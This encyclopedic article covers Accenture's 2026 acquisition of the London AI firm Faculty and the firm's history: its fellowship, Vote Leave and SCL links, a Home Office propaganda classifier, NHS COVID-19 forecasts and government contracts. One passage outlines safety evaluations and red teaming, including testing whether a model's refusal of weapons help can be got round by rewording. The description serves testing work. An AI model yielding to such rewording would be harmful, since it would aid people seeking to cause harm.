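# Accenture's Acquisition of the UK AI Firm Faculty

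## Accenture, Faculty and the sale in outline

Faculty is a London company that builds artificial intelligence (AI) systems for businesses and governments, sells software for making business decisions, and tests AI models for safety. Marc Warner and two co-founders started it in 2014. It traded first as Advanced Skills Initiative and then as ASI Data Science, and took its present name in February 2019. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting and technology services companies, agreed to buy Faculty on 6 January 2026 and completed the purchase on 16 March. The companies did not disclose the price, but press reports put it at more than $1 billion.

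Faculty added only a little over 400 people to Accenture's workforce of about 814,000, or roughly one in 2,000. But Warner, who had run Faculty, became chief technology officer of the whole group. Faculty also had an unusual past for a firm of its size. Its clients once included Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. The National Health Service (NHS) used a Faculty system for early warning of problems during the COVID-19 pandemic. The company also worked on safety with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of AI models, as eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) recounts.

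### What Accenture sells

Accenture mainly sells the work of its staff, mostly to very large organisations. Morningstar's *Accenture PLC* lists consulting, system integration and business process outsourcing among the company's services. Consulting is advice on how to run or reorganise a business. System integration means making software from many suppliers work together inside one organisation. In outsourcing, Accenture takes over a function such as payroll, accounts or customer support and runs it for the client, often for years. Morningstar ranks Accenture as the world's largest professional services company by number of employees.

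Accenture's latest fact sheet reports revenue of $74.2 billion for the year to 31 August 2026, from more than 9,000 clients, including about three quarters of the Fortune Global 500 and every G7 government. Health and public-service clients paid $15.2 billion, a fifth of the total, so Faculty's government work joined a business that was already very large. Revenue per employee was about $91,000, which is typical of a company that grows by hiring. In most of its business, Accenture needs more staff to sell more, unlike a software company, which can sell another copy of its product without hiring anyone.

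Accenture reports this income in two nearly equal parts. According to AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of the results that Accenture presented on 1 October 2026, consulting brought in $36.9 billion over the year and managed services $37.3 billion. Consulting includes technology projects with a beginning and an end. Managed services are long contracts under which Accenture operates a client's technology or back office. Investors watch the two parts separately, along with bookings, the value of newly signed contracts. In June, S&P Global (2026) noted that bookings were below expectations, particularly in managed services, and that management had narrowed its forecast for the year's growth. By the last quarter, managed-services bookings had recovered to a record $12.8 billion.

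### How it earns money from AI

Accenture earns its fees by getting other companies' AI models to work inside its clients' businesses, rather than by competing with OpenAI or Anthropic to build large models. If an insurer wants AI to handle claims, for example, consultants work out which steps a model could take over and what the staff would do instead. Engineers then clean up the insurer's data, connect it to a model (often one the insurer already rents through its cloud provider) and build the controls around it. After that, Accenture may run the whole claims operation. It can charge for all of this, and the model may be a small part of the bill. According to AlphaSense's summary, much of the growth still comes from preparing data and computer systems, because clients are at very different stages of readiness.

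The size of Accenture's AI business depends on what is counted. Fairfield (2026) reported in *Accenture CEO* that, according to the October results call, more than 400 clients had begun their first advanced AI work with the company during the year. Julie Sweet, Accenture's chief executive, said on the same call that AI was now part of all its work, which, if true, makes it hard to calculate a separate total for AI. Growth in its work with AI suppliers is easier to track. In March, Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) reported the company's forecast that its work with newer partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir, an American data-software company, would more than double. By October, revenue tied to eight such partners had more than doubled in a year, as forecast, and bookings had more than tripled.

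AI also threatens the way Accenture charges. More than 65% of its bookings are now for fixed-price work, where the client pays for a result rather than for hours. If AI lets ten people do what fifteen did before, Accenture keeps the saving on a contract it has already signed. But the client can ask for a lower price at renewal, and AlphaSense's summary records lower pricing in many parts of the business in the final quarter. Sweet's answer is that cheaper delivery wins more work than it loses. Accenture is also looking for income that does not depend on headcount, and increasingly buys businesses that do not charge by the person, such as Ookla, which sells measurements of network performance. Faculty only partly fits this plan. Its software could earn money in the same way, but most of its 400 people do skilled work for clients, much as Accenture's own staff do.

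### What Faculty does

The oldest and most straightforward part of Faculty's business is building custom AI systems. A client brings a problem and some data, and a team of data scientists and engineers, many of whom have doctorates, designs, builds and helps deploy a system. The best-known example is the Early Warning System, which Faculty built for the NHS during the pandemic to forecast hospital admissions. eWeek reports that Faculty has had more than 250 customers since it was founded. According to Faculty, as reported by the trade site IT Brief, its revenue quadrupled in four years.

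This is consulting and system integration under another name, but Faculty differs from Accenture's other technology teams in that it works only on AI. Such a company is usually called an "AI-native firm", meaning one built around AI from the start. This is a marketing term, with no agreed test for who qualifies. In January, Faculty (2026) announced the sale and described itself as an "AI native services and products business". The March announcement called its 400 employees "AI native professionals", and Warner used the same adjective for the condition that most other companies have yet to reach. Because the term is applied to the firm, its staff and a goal for its customers, it is best read as praise.

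Faculty's software product, Frontier, belongs to a category that its sellers call decision intelligence, meaning software that predicts the results of possible choices and searches for the best one. Ordinary business analytics only reports and forecasts. A drug company's reporting tool, for instance, can show how many patients each hospital has recruited to a clinical trial, and a forecasting tool can estimate when the trial will have enough. A decision-intelligence tool would take the planner's options, such as opening ten more sites in Poland or starting two months later, estimate the cost and finishing date under each, and look for the best combination. Accenture and Faculty were already doing this kind of work with the drug maker Novartis when the sale completed. The January announcement credited Frontier with "advanced simulation and optimization capabilities". The simulation is a computer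 model of the client's operations on which a planner can try out decisions first. Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) described the product more modestly, as a tool for synthesising business data. Its headline called Faculty a rival to Palantir, which is many times larger.

The name Frontier is sometimes confused with "frontier models", the AI industry's term for the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Frontier is unrelated to these models.

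Faculty's third line of business is AI safety, where it does work on frontier models. Much of this work consists of safety evaluations, which are structured tests of whether a model can do harm, helps people do harm, or ignores the limits its makers have set. A tester might check whether a model gives useful help to somebody trying to make a weapon, and then whether that person could get the help by rewording a refused request. Deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave are called red teaming. An evaluator has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as a dangerous answer and judge how far a laboratory result applies to real use. Two competent teams can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, so it matters who does the evaluation and who pays for it.

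Faculty's safety work differs from the rest of its business, which sells systems for customers such as NHS managers and drug companies to use. Model developers and governments buy safety evaluations to find out what is wrong with a model, and the findings may be unwelcome to the company that made it.

### From agreement to completion

A company is usually sold in two steps, signing and closing, often some months apart. Before signing, the buyer examines the target's accounts, contracts and staff, and the two sides negotiate. The purchase agreement they sign sets out the price or a formula for calculating it, each side's promises, and the closing conditions, which must be met before ownership can pass. These commonly include clearance from competition authorities and, where the target does sensitive work, clearance under national security rules.

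Signing the agreement binds both parties but does not transfer ownership. Until completion, which Americans call closing, the seller keeps running the business and the buyer cannot direct it, because competition law generally forbids two companies from merging their operations before they have permission. The deal can lapse if a condition is still unmet at the agreed deadline. At completion, the buyer pays, receives the shares and starts including the target's sales and costs in its accounts.

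The wait can push a purchase into the next financial year. Accenture expected to spend about $3 billion by the end of its financial year in August 2026 on a group of companies, including Dragos, that protect industrial machinery from cyberattack. The timing of regulators' decisions delayed those purchases until September.

Accenture and Faculty announced the sale agreement on 6 January 2026, and Accenture (2026) announced completion on 16 March, 69 days later. Accounts that date the purchase to January use the date of the agreement. Until completion, Faculty remained an independent company and Warner was only its chief executive. Accenture's results for the year to August 2026 therefore include about five and a half months of Faculty's business, an amount too small to notice in the $74.2 billion total.

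### What Accenture said it was getting

In its announcements, Accenture named Faculty's staff, its product Frontier and its chief executive. The "more than 400" data scientists, engineers and other staff moved to Accenture at completion. Frontier became part of a range of Accenture software for connecting a client's data, AI models and business processes.

Warner's appointment was unusual. Founders of small specialist firms often stay on to run them after a sale, as Warner did at Faculty, but he also became chief technology officer of the whole Accenture group, of which Faculty was a tiny part, and joined its Global Management Committee. Sweet said that she would work with him on technology strategy and its execution, and on attracting talent. One could read the appointment as a sign of how highly Accenture rated Warner, or of how much it wanted to be seen changing. Bloomberg leaned towards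 the second reading in its January report, which placed the purchase within an effort by the consultancy "to recast itself as a leader in the technology".

The companies cited safety among their reasons from the beginning, but at first mainly by promising clients "safe and secure" AI, as they did in January and March. On the October results call, Accenture's management told investors that it had bought Faculty partly for its deep experience in safety, and that it would spend $1 billion over five years on a safety business. Both statements may well be sincere, but the October one came two weeks after Accenture had won a large piece of safety work for Faculty to lead, and that success may have influenced how management remembered its motives.

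That work was a partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for Faculty to lead a team that tests Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

The price is less clear than what the sale included. Several reports called Faculty a unicorn, a private company valued at $1 billion or more. A private company's value is normally the one investors agreed on when they last bought shares, and it isn't tested daily on a stock market. IT Brief reported that Faculty passed the $1 billion mark before the deal with Accenture, which would mean investors had already valued it that highly as an independent company. Other reports treated the sale itself as what took Faculty past the mark. In that case, the figure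 reflects what a single buyer, with its own reasons for wanting Faculty, was willing to pay to own it outright.

The sale raises four questions: what Accenture bought, what it paid, why it wanted a company of 400 people when it already had hundreds of thousands of employees, and how the change of owner has affected Faculty's public and safety work. The last question matters even to people who have never hired either company. British ministries and the NHS gave Faculty contracts when it was an independent British firm, and it now belongs to a Dublin-based multinational with government clients all over the world. The difficulty is more direct in safety testing, because Accenture makes money by helping clients use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and now owns a company whose job includes finding flaws in those models.

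## 2014 to 2019: a training scheme for scientists, the Brexit campaign and the Home Office

### The fellowship

Faculty began as a training course that Marc Warner, Angie Ma and Andy Brookes started in February 2014 to help people with science doctorates find work outside universities. Warner had a doctorate in quantum computing and a research fellowship in physics at Harvard, Ma had a doctorate in physics, and Brookes had worked as a computer scientist for more than ten years (Donnelly, 2017, *39. ASI Data Science*).

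Warner and Ma had been doctoral students at the London Centre for Nanotechnology. The centre's *LCN Scientists launch Data Science Fellowship*, written before the January 2016 intake, names Daniel Hulme, a computer science lecturer at University College London (UCL), as a third founder and does not mention Brookes. Faculty's own histories list Brookes as a founder and do not mention Hulme.

The course, which the company called a fellowship, took eight weeks full time and was free for fellows. The host companies paid a fee, which was £15,000 in March 2018, according to Middle East Eye's *Home Office-backed data scientists fighting IS online worked on projects with SCL*. Fellows spent six of the eight weeks on a project at the host company, while Faculty's staff trained and mentored them. The host got a scientist's work on a problem it chose, and time to assess someone it might want to hire.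 Ma's pitch was that scientists already had 90% of the skills a data scientist needs, and that the course would teach them the rest.

Fifty people went through the first three rounds. A total of 110 organisations had hosted fellows by March 2018, and about 300 fellows and 200 companies had taken part by 2021. Faculty listed the BBC, Tesco, the NHS, Amnesty International and London Irish rugby club among the project partners. The fellowship has lasted longer than anything else from the company's first years, and Computer Weekly's *Accenture acquires UK AI firm linked to Vote Leave campaign* reported in January 2026 that Accenture plans to extend it worldwide.

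### From placements to consulting

The fellowship could not have supported a large company. If each of the 300 fellows brought in £15,000, the scheme earned £4.5 million in seven years, or roughly £640,000 a year. That would not pay the "more than 40 employees" whom HuffPost UK's *Dr Marc Warner*, a short profile, credits to the company after only two years. (Faculty's own later history gives it "barely 20" in 2017. The two figures are hard to reconcile.)

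The placements brought Faculty into contact with possible customers. After a physicist had worked on its data for six weeks, a host company had some idea of what a bigger project could do and knew whom to ask for one. Nobody has published a count of the hosts that became clients, but easyJet, the BBC and Tesco appear both among the project partners that Middle East Eye found on Faculty's website and in Donnelly's list of clients. By late 2016 Faculty was selling consulting and training, and recruiting data specialists for businesses from among its former fellows. It had also built SherlockML, a software platform on which a client's data scientists could store data, analyse it and share their results.

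In November 2016 Faculty raised £1.5 million. According to City A.M.'s *AI firm ASI Data Science raises £1.5m investment*, the backers included Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, and LocalGlobe, the venture capital fund of Saul and Robin Klein, who had earlier invested in Zoopla and TransferWise. Six months later the company said it had completed more than 150 projects, and by February 2019 it put the total at more than 300. It did not say how many of these were fellows' placements.

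### The work for Vote Leave

Dominic Cummings, the director of Vote Leave, hired Faculty in 2016 for the referendum campaign. Vote Leave is usually said to have paid £114,000, the figure in the Observer's 2017 reporting and in Peter Geoghegan's book *Democracy for Sale* (2020). Middle East Eye found only about £72,000 in the spending records that Vote Leave filed with the Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign finance in Britain. Neither figure comes with an explanation of the difference, but perhaps one total includes invoices that the other misses.

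The records list the money under "advertising" and "market research", which reveals little about the work. The Week's *Vote Leave’s AI firm handed government contracts worth £3m*, quoting the Guardian, calls it data modelling. In an election campaign, this usually means using polls, past results and census figures to estimate how likely different groups are to support each side and to vote. The campaign can then spend its money on people who might change their minds or on supporters who might not vote.

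Cummings has made large claims for this work without always naming the company. According to the New Statesman, he published a 3,000-word essay in October 2016 that credited physicists with much of the victory. A blog post, *Dept. of Physicists Can Do Stuff* (2019), summarises a talk in which he said they read the academic research on elections, decided that much of it was wrong and adapted the rest to the referendum. He said they also invented some techniques of their own and wrote new software that ran during the campaign. Cummings directed the campaign, so he was explaining his own success. Leave won by 52% to 48%, a margin so narrow that almost anyone who worked for the winning side can claim to have made the difference. No outside test has separated the effect of the modelling from that of the slogans, the advertising or the state of public opinion.

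Ben Warner, Marc's brother, linked the company to the campaign's modelling. He studied the magnetism of single molecules as a physicist at UCL before leaving research to join Faculty. In 2019 the Sunday Times described him as a key figure in Vote Leave's computer modelling. According to a 2020 Telegraph profile of Marc Warner, Ben worked with Cummings on the campaign before it hired Faculty, so the family connection may have brought in the contract. It is unclear how much of the modelling he did as a Faculty employee and how much independently.

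### The payments from Dynamic Maps

Cummings went on paying Faculty after the referendum. In October 2017 he set up a private company, Dynamic Maps, registered as a computer consultancy. It paid Faculty almost £260,000 during 2018 and 2019, more than twice the larger of the two figures for Vote Leave. The Guardian uncovered the payments in July 2020, by which time Cummings was the prime minister's chief adviser and Faculty had won at least 13 government contracts.

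Both sides refused to say what the money was for. Faculty's lawyers denied that Cummings had given the company preferential treatment, a denial that Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) also records, but this does not explain the payments. Dynamic Maps' accounts do not explain them either. The company was small enough to be exempt from an audit, and The Canary, a left-wing news site, pointed out that the public could not tell where Dynamic Maps had got a quarter of a million pounds to spend. It may have been passing on work for its own clients, or Cummings may have wanted research done. The payments show that the business relationship lasted at least two years longer than the campaign, but not that it led to any government contract.

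Much of what the public knows about Faculty's politics comes from the Guardian and the Observer, then sister papers whose owner had a financial interest in the company. In 2019 GMG Ventures, the investment arm that the Guardian's owner finances, bought about £1.3 million of shares in a funding round that reportedly valued Faculty at £80 million. *The Guardian's investment arm profits from controversial Dominic Cummings-linked data firm* (Armitage, 2020) treats this as an embarrassment for the paper's journalists. The stake hardly weakens their reporting, since a shareholder would gain from favourable coverage and the Guardian's was mostly hostile. Its critical articles also disclosed the stake.

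### Cambridge Analytica

In May 2017 the Observer published *The great British Brexit robbery*, an investigation by Carole Cadwalladr into the data companies around the Leave campaigns. One was Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that became notorious in 2018 over allegations that it had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users without permission. Cadwalladr reported that staff had moved between Faculty and Cambridge Analytica and that the two had hosted events together. Her reporting established that people in the two companies knew each other, but not that they worked together on the referendum.

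In March 2018, Middle East Eye reviewed the fellowship projects described on Faculty's website and found that fellows had worked on at least ten projects for SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, since 2014. For one of them, in 2015, a fellow called Jack Hansom built models that predicted people's personalities from their Facebook "likes". Hansom explained in a presentation posted online that the purpose was to tailor election advertising to individual voters. Another project compared candidates for the American presidency and looked for the issues that mattered to each one's supporters. Others dealt with voter turnout and with "micro-targeting", which means sending different messages to very small groups.

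Faculty replied that it had only trained and mentored the fellows. SCL had chosen and managed the projects, the data had stayed on SCL's computers, and SCL was one of 110 organisations in the scheme. The last of the projects took place in 2016. Faculty said that it had never worked with SCL or Cambridge Analytica "formally or informally" apart from the placements, and that none of its own work had involved private Facebook data or micro-targeting.

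The reply is consistent with the evidence if a fellow's project does not count as Faculty's work. That distinction is reasonable for deciding who was responsible for the data, which Faculty says it never held, but it is less convincing as a description of the business, because Faculty advertised the projects on its website and charged the hosts a fee. If SCL paid £15,000 for each of ten placements, it spent £150,000, more than Vote Leave did. Faculty also sold placements to public bodies, winning a £32,000 contract in 2018 for fellowships that put data scientists into city governments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Brexit-Related Firm Wins Government Contracts Related to AI and Data Mining* reports.

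The record does not support two more serious suspicions. Cambridge Analytica admitted that SCL Elections had licensed Facebook data in 2014 from a research company that lacked most people's consent, but nobody has shown that Hansom's project used it. Middle East Eye, which gave the most detail on the link with SCL, wrote that there was "no suggestion" that Faculty had worked with SCL or Cambridge Analytica for Vote Leave.

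### A tool for finding Islamic State videos

By then Faculty was better known for a job it had done for the Home Office, the British interior ministry. In 2017 terrorists killed people at a concert in Manchester and in attacks in London, including one at Westminster. Officials believed that online propaganda from Islamic State had helped to radicalise the attackers, but the large platforms said that no software could detect the group's videos reliably enough. Tom Drew, who ran data work in the Home Office's counter-terrorism unit, looked for a company willing to try and chose Faculty for the job, which cost £600,000.

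The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, announced the tool in February 2018 on a visit to San Francisco. The Home Office's press release, *New technology revealed to help fight terrorist content online*, presented it as a way to help smaller sites, such as Vimeo and pCloud. The biggest companies had already built systems for their own platforms. Islamic State supporters had used more than 400 platforms in 2017, and many of these could not afford to develop their own tools. Speed mattered too, because most links to a new propaganda video appeared within two hours of its release.

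The tool is a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort items into categories. Faculty trained it on more than 1,000 Islamic State videos. The details are secret, but *Home Office*, a case study Faculty published years later, outlines the method. The program looked for typical songs, symbols and faces. It also transcribed the speech in each video and ran a second set of classifiers on the text, then combined all these signals into a single result. It used no data about the uploader or their contacts, partly because the platforms would not share it and partly because Drew wanted to show that the video alone was enough.

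YouTube's engineers had told the Home Office that they would consider such a tool feasible only if it wrongly flagged no more than 0.005% of harmless videos, or five in 100,000. A tool that just met this standard would wrongly flag an average of 0.5 videos in a sample of 10,000 harmless ones, so finding no errors in a sample that size would prove very little. Faculty therefore needed hundreds of thousands of videos. For several weeks it downloaded the first few thousand videos uploaded worldwide in each hour of the day and ran them all through the program. The Home Office's chief scientific adviser checked the method and was satisfied with it.

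### What the published figures mean

The Home Office announced that the tool could detect 94% of Islamic State propaganda "with 99.995% accuracy". The accuracy figure is the share of harmless videos that the tool correctly leaves alone, which means the tool wrongly flags about 50 of every million harmless videos.

The press release then wrongly said that out of a million randomly selected videos, "only 50 would require additional human review". Reviewers would have to check every flagged video, including the real propaganda, because they would not know beforehand which ones were false alarms. The Home Office and Faculty both conceded the error to Channel 4's fact-checkers, according to *The government is fighting ISIS online but could it censor journalists*.

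The tool's usefulness depends on what share of a site's videos are propaganda, a figure the Home Office did not publish. If a million new videos include 100 from Islamic State, the tool catches 94 of them and wrongly flags about 50 others, so about two in three of the 144 flagged videos are propaganda. (Channel 4 worked the same example and got 150 flagged videos because it counted all 100 as caught.) If the million include only ten from Islamic State, the same tool catches about nine but still wrongly flags about 50, because nearly all the videos are harmless in both cases. About one in six of the 59 flagged videos is then propaganda.

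| Propaganda videos per million | Caught | False alarms | Total flagged | Share of flagged videos that are propaganda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 940 | 50 | 990 | 95% |
| 100 | 94 | 50 | 144 | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 50 | 59 | 16% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 51 | 2% |

For *n* propaganda videos per million, the share in the last column is very nearly 0.94*n* divided by (0.94*n* + 50). It passes one half when *n* is about 53. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, and it affects every search for something rare, from cancer screening to airport security. The tool is still useful, because watching 59 videos to find nine is far better than watching a million. But a site where propaganda is this scarce can't delete flagged videos automatically unless it is willing to remove about five harmless videos for every real one.

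Faculty's case study repeats part of the original mistake. Faculty calculates that the tool would wrongly flag 250 of the five million videos uploaded to YouTube each day, "enough for a single human moderator to check". That figure is correct, but the moderator would also have to check the propaganda that the tool correctly flagged. If 100 in every million uploads were propaganda, the total would be about 720 videos a day.

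Both published rates also come from fairly favourable conditions. The training videos were official or nearly official productions of Islamic State's media agencies, which John Gibson, Faculty's director of data science, described to Channel 4 as a kind of canon. The tool might do worse on a supporter's home-made video. The false-alarm rate came from a random sample of the internet, in which most videos look nothing like jihadist propaganda and are easy to clear. News footage from Syria is harder, and it is also what a platform would least want to delete by accident. Eliot Higgins, the founder of the investigative site Bellingcat, had already lost videos when YouTube's software misclassified his research as extremism. Gibson said that he did not know whether such footage set off more false alarms, although Faculty had trained the model hard to avoid them. The case study says that the tool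 could tell propaganda from news and prayer videos, but gives no separate error rate for them.

### Evasion and adoption

Wired covered the launch under the headline *Isis could easily dodge the UK's AI-powered propaganda blockade*. Islamic State's official videos had a nearly uniform style, from the music to the graphics. In *UK launches AI tool to identify terrorist propaganda*, van Hooijdonk reports a warning from Charlie Winter, a researcher at the International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation, that a program that learned this style might fail when the style changed. Faculty said at the time that it had an answer but kept it secret. The answer may be the one given in the case study, that the tool also judged what the speakers said, so the group could not escape it without changing its message. This defence is plausible for sermons and speeches, but it would help less with videos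 that contain little speech. Faculty has published no test against videos altered to evade the tool.

The lack of users proved a bigger problem than evasion. At the launch, Warner said the software would work only if companies adopted it, IBTimes UK reported. In April 2019, 14 months later, the Financial Times found that none had, even though the software was free.

The case study, written for prospective customers, does not mention this. It says that the Home Office made the tool free to smaller platforms, which is true but does not show that they used it. It then lists what the large ones achieved in the following year. YouTube's software, for example, was removing more than 80% of violent extremist videos before any user reported them. Those companies used their own systems. Faculty argues that its tool had proved the job possible and so left them without an excuse. Matt Collins, then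 a senior Home Office official, recalls in the case study that the tool turned talks with the platforms from policy disputes into technical discussions. That may well be right, but nobody from a platform confirms it. The claim comes from Faculty's staff and the officials who commissioned the work, and Drew himself later joined Faculty.

The dates in the case study are also unreliable. It says that Theresa May, then prime minister, told the United Nations in September 2018 that platforms must remove propaganda within two hours, and that she already knew from Faculty's work that they could. May made that demand in September 2017, five months before the Home Office announced the tool. According to the case study, Faculty was still building it when terrorists attacked in Marseille and Manhattan in October 2017.

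The project was a success for Faculty whether or not anyone used the software, because it gave a small firm, whose earlier work included a training scheme and a referendum campaign, a reference from the Home Office's counter-terrorism staff. Ma recalls senior people in government telling their colleagues to talk to the company.

### A new name

On 8 February 2019 the company changed its name from ASI Data Science to Faculty. In the announcement, Faculty's *hello world* (2019), Warner wrote that the new name stood for a community as well as for human and machine intelligence, and connected the change with the company's fifth anniversary. The company also renamed SherlockML. Warner did not mention the reports about SCL, which had appeared less than a year earlier, and no evidence has emerged that the company changed its name to distance itself from them. The announcement listed strategy advice,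 training, software and a research programme on AI safety, and described the fellowship as the company's starting point.

Wired reported in 2021 that Faculty said it had also stopped doing political work in 2019. Faculty meant work for campaigns and parties, not for governments, which were becoming more important customers. Outsiders cannot fully check the claim, because payments from Dynamic Maps continued into 2019 and their purpose is still unknown. Ben Warner continued to work in politics after leaving the company. Cummings brought him in to run the Conservative Party's private forecasting model for the general election of December 2019. The model predicted 364 seats for the party, which won 365. Warner then became a data adviser in Downing Street.

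## 2020 and 2021: hospital forecasts and the dispute over pandemic contracts

NHSX, a digital technology unit run jointly by the NHS and the health department, hired Faculty to support a new AI laboratory for the health service weeks before the pandemic took hold in Britain. In a written statement to the public inquiry into the pandemic, Warner (2023) says that Faculty won the contract in open competition and signed it on 13 February 2020. On 3 March, Warner offered NHSX's chief executive, Matthew Gould, help with COVID-19, and Gould accepted. Faculty then moved its chief executive, chief technology officer, director of AI and director of health onto the pandemic full time, though it had never before dedicated any of them to a single project.

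### Collecting the data

Officials had very little live data on the epidemic at that point. According to Warner, senior decision-makers worked from printed slides, and people in the meetings calculated by hand how the disease would spread. Warner recalls that the slides once gave the virus's doubling time as six to seven days, although the data showed two to three. Over two weeks, an epidemic grows between four- and fivefold if it doubles every six and a half days, and almost fiftyfold if it doubles every two and a half.

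Faculty first helped gather and check figures from across the NHS and combine them in the COVID-19 Datastore, which Palantir, Microsoft, Amazon and Google also worked on. This was difficult partly because officials counted things differently. If a patient entered intensive care at 11 p.m., after the doctors' rounds, one set of figures might count the patient that day and another the next day. Either rule is sensible, but mixing them creates false rises and falls in the data.

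### How the forecasts worked

Faculty then built the Early Warning System, which forecast COVID-19 admissions up to three weeks ahead for each hospital trust in England (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals). It also forecast the type of bed the patients were likely to need. The fullest public description is *COVID-19 Early Warning System* (2022), a case study that Faculty wrote for the technology trade association techUK.

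The system used daily hospital admissions reports, positive COVID-19 tests, calls to the NHS's 111 advice line, and Apple and Google data on people's movements. People who fall ill often ring 111 or take a test some days before they are sick enough for hospital, so a rise in calls or positive tests suggests that admissions will soon rise. Movement can give an even earlier signal, because it affects how many people catch the virus. Faculty later tried to add traces of the virus in waste water and validated a model that used them, but the national monitoring programme went on hold shortly afterwards.

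Faculty combined these signals in a Bayesian hierarchical model. The model is hierarchical because it treats trusts in the same region as related but not identical. It is Bayesian because it starts with a range of plausible values and narrows that range as data arrive, so its output is a set of possible outcomes with probabilities attached. The method suits small numbers. If a trust admitted four COVID-19 patients last week and six this week, the 50% rise could be the start of a wave or simply chance, and data from nearby trusts help to tell which.

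Faculty has not published its equations, but a textbook version shows the principle. The estimated growth at one trust is

*w* × (the trust's own growth) + (1 − *w*) × (the regional average), where *w* = τ² / (τ² + *s*²).

τ measures how much trusts in the region usually differ from one another, and *s* measures the uncertainty in the trust's own figure. Suppose a trust's own data suggest weekly growth of 50%, the regional average is 10% and τ is 10 percentage points. For a small trust with an *s* of 20 points, *w* is 0.2 and the estimate is 18%, close to the regional average. A large trust has more data, so its own figure gets more weight. With an *s* of 5 points, *w* is 0.8 and the estimate is 42%.

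Each forecast came with a range, or confidence interval, and the dashboard showed how reliable earlier ranges had been. If ranges are supposed to contain the true figure 80% of the time, about eight in ten past results should have fallen inside them. If only five in ten did, planners know the ranges are too narrow and can allow for it. Users could also plot actual admissions over old forecasts.

The dashboard also broke each forecast down by its inputs, showing managers how much came from the trust's own recent admissions and how much from local tests. Warner argues that this helped people choose the right response, since community spread might call for local restrictions, while spread inside a hospital calls for better hygiene. But the breakdown shows which data raised the forecast, which is not always what caused the infections, since positive tests also go up when more people take tests.

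### How the NHS used them, and how accurate they were

By May 2022 Faculty reported about 1,000 users, 137 trusts and 500 forecasts a day. Managers could look at a single trust, a region or the whole of England. Warner said the NHS's incident directors, who ran the national response, checked the forecasts daily and used them with other information to decide when to move patients between hospitals and where to send ventilators. If one trust looked likely to run short of intensive care beds in ten days and its neighbour did not, they had time to act. Keith Willett, the senior incident director, said in the techUK case study that the team could review problems likely in the next one to two weeks and agree precautions with local leaders. Trusts also used the forecasts to judge how much routine surgery they could restart.

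Some of the predictions went to SPI-M, the group of modellers that advised the government on the epidemic. Warner thinks SPI-M combined them with many other forecasts, so their effect on national policy is impossible to trace.

Faculty says in the case study that the system helped supply managers direct ventilators and oxygen "so no hospital has run out". It acknowledges that those managers also had local knowledge and other data, and no one has published an estimate of how they would have managed without the forecasts.

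The only published measure of accuracy comes from Faculty. In *Forecasting hospital demand and capacity at the height of the pandemic*, a page on its website, the company says that its system was 112% better at predicting admissions than "a simpler model". It does not name the model, the period or the measure. Since errors can't fall by more than 100%, the figure may mean that the simpler model's errors were 2.12 times as large, in which case Faculty's system cut them by about 53%. That would be a good result against a sensible model, but much less impressive if the simpler model assumed that admissions would stay the same during a month in which they doubled.

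Faculty reports on its website that the system made more than half a million predictions, but Warner told the inquiry that it had provided "millions of accurate individual predictions". The difference may come from counting a three-week forecast as either one prediction or 21.

No accuracy study by the NHS or outside researchers appears to exist. Warner points out that the system kept working after SPI-M stopped producing forecasts, and that it won independent awards. Praise from Willett and from Ming Tang, NHS England's chief data officer, is good evidence that senior managers valued the system. But both gave their statements for Faculty's case study, and neither mentioned an error rate.

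### The contracts

The published notices show at least six awards to Faculty for pandemic work, worth a little over £4.5 million in total. The largest, for £2,331,398, began on 1 April 2020. Contracts Finder (2020), the government's public register, describes it only as professional services for the AI laboratory, but the file name of the attached contract refers to a COVID-19 data cell. The original NHSX contract, for £930,000, is listed in a separate Contracts Finder (2020) notice.

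Other departments hired Faculty to track the epidemic's effect on the economy. Tussell's *Advanced analytics taskforce 2019* (2020), an entry in a commercial database of public contracts, records £264,000 from the business department for tools to monitor company closures and decide which businesses needed money most. A second Tussell entry with the same title records another £120,000 for more of this work. In 2021 NHSX hired Faculty again, to test AI tools on a national collection of chest scans (Contracts Finder, 2021).

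| Date of award | Buyer | Work | Value | Days until a notice appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2020 | NHSX | AI laboratory, then COVID-19 | £930,000 | 286 |
| 20 March 2020 | Business department | Effects on companies | £264,000 | 11 |
| 1 April 2020 | NHSX | COVID-19 data | £2,331,398 | 155 |
| 9 April 2020 | Housing ministry | Effects on local communities | £400,000 | 48 |
| 23 June 2020 | Business department | Effects on companies | £120,000 | 56 |
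| 1 March 2021 | NHSX | Testing AI on chest scans | £499,963 | 10 |

Later accounts disagree about whether the Department of Health or the housing ministry made the £400,000 award. Tussell's *Data scientists for MHCLG Covid-19 response* (2020) shows that the buyer was the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government. The accounts that name the health department quote an "urgent need to bring in additional analytics support", but Paul's *UK Gov Contract Awarded to Vote Leave AI Firm, Faculty* attributes the same words to the housing ministry, so the accounts almost certainly describe one contract.

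Press totals for all of Faculty's government work since 2018 rose quickly during 2020. In May The New European, following the Guardian, reported seven contracts worth more than £280,000. Most of that came from a £250,000 review in 2019 of how government could adopt AI. Privacy International's *Faculty wins £400,000 UK government contract to analyse social media data*, summarising a Guardian report from June, gives at least nine contracts and £1.6 million. By July the total was 13 contracts and £3 million, according to The New European's *Dominic Cummings pays Vote Leave firm via private company*.

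In November the National Audit Office (NAO), which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, also published a figure of £3 million, but it covered only the three awards of £2.3 million, £400,000 and £264,000. The July total is very unlikely to have included the £2.3 million contract, because no notice of that contract appeared until September and, together with the £930,000 one, it would have come to almost £3.3 million. Adding that contract and the £120,000 award that became public in August to the July figure gives a rough total of nearly £5.5 million for 2018 to 2020, which is probably closer than either £3 million figure. Warner said in October 2020 that about 80% of Faculty's business came from private companies.

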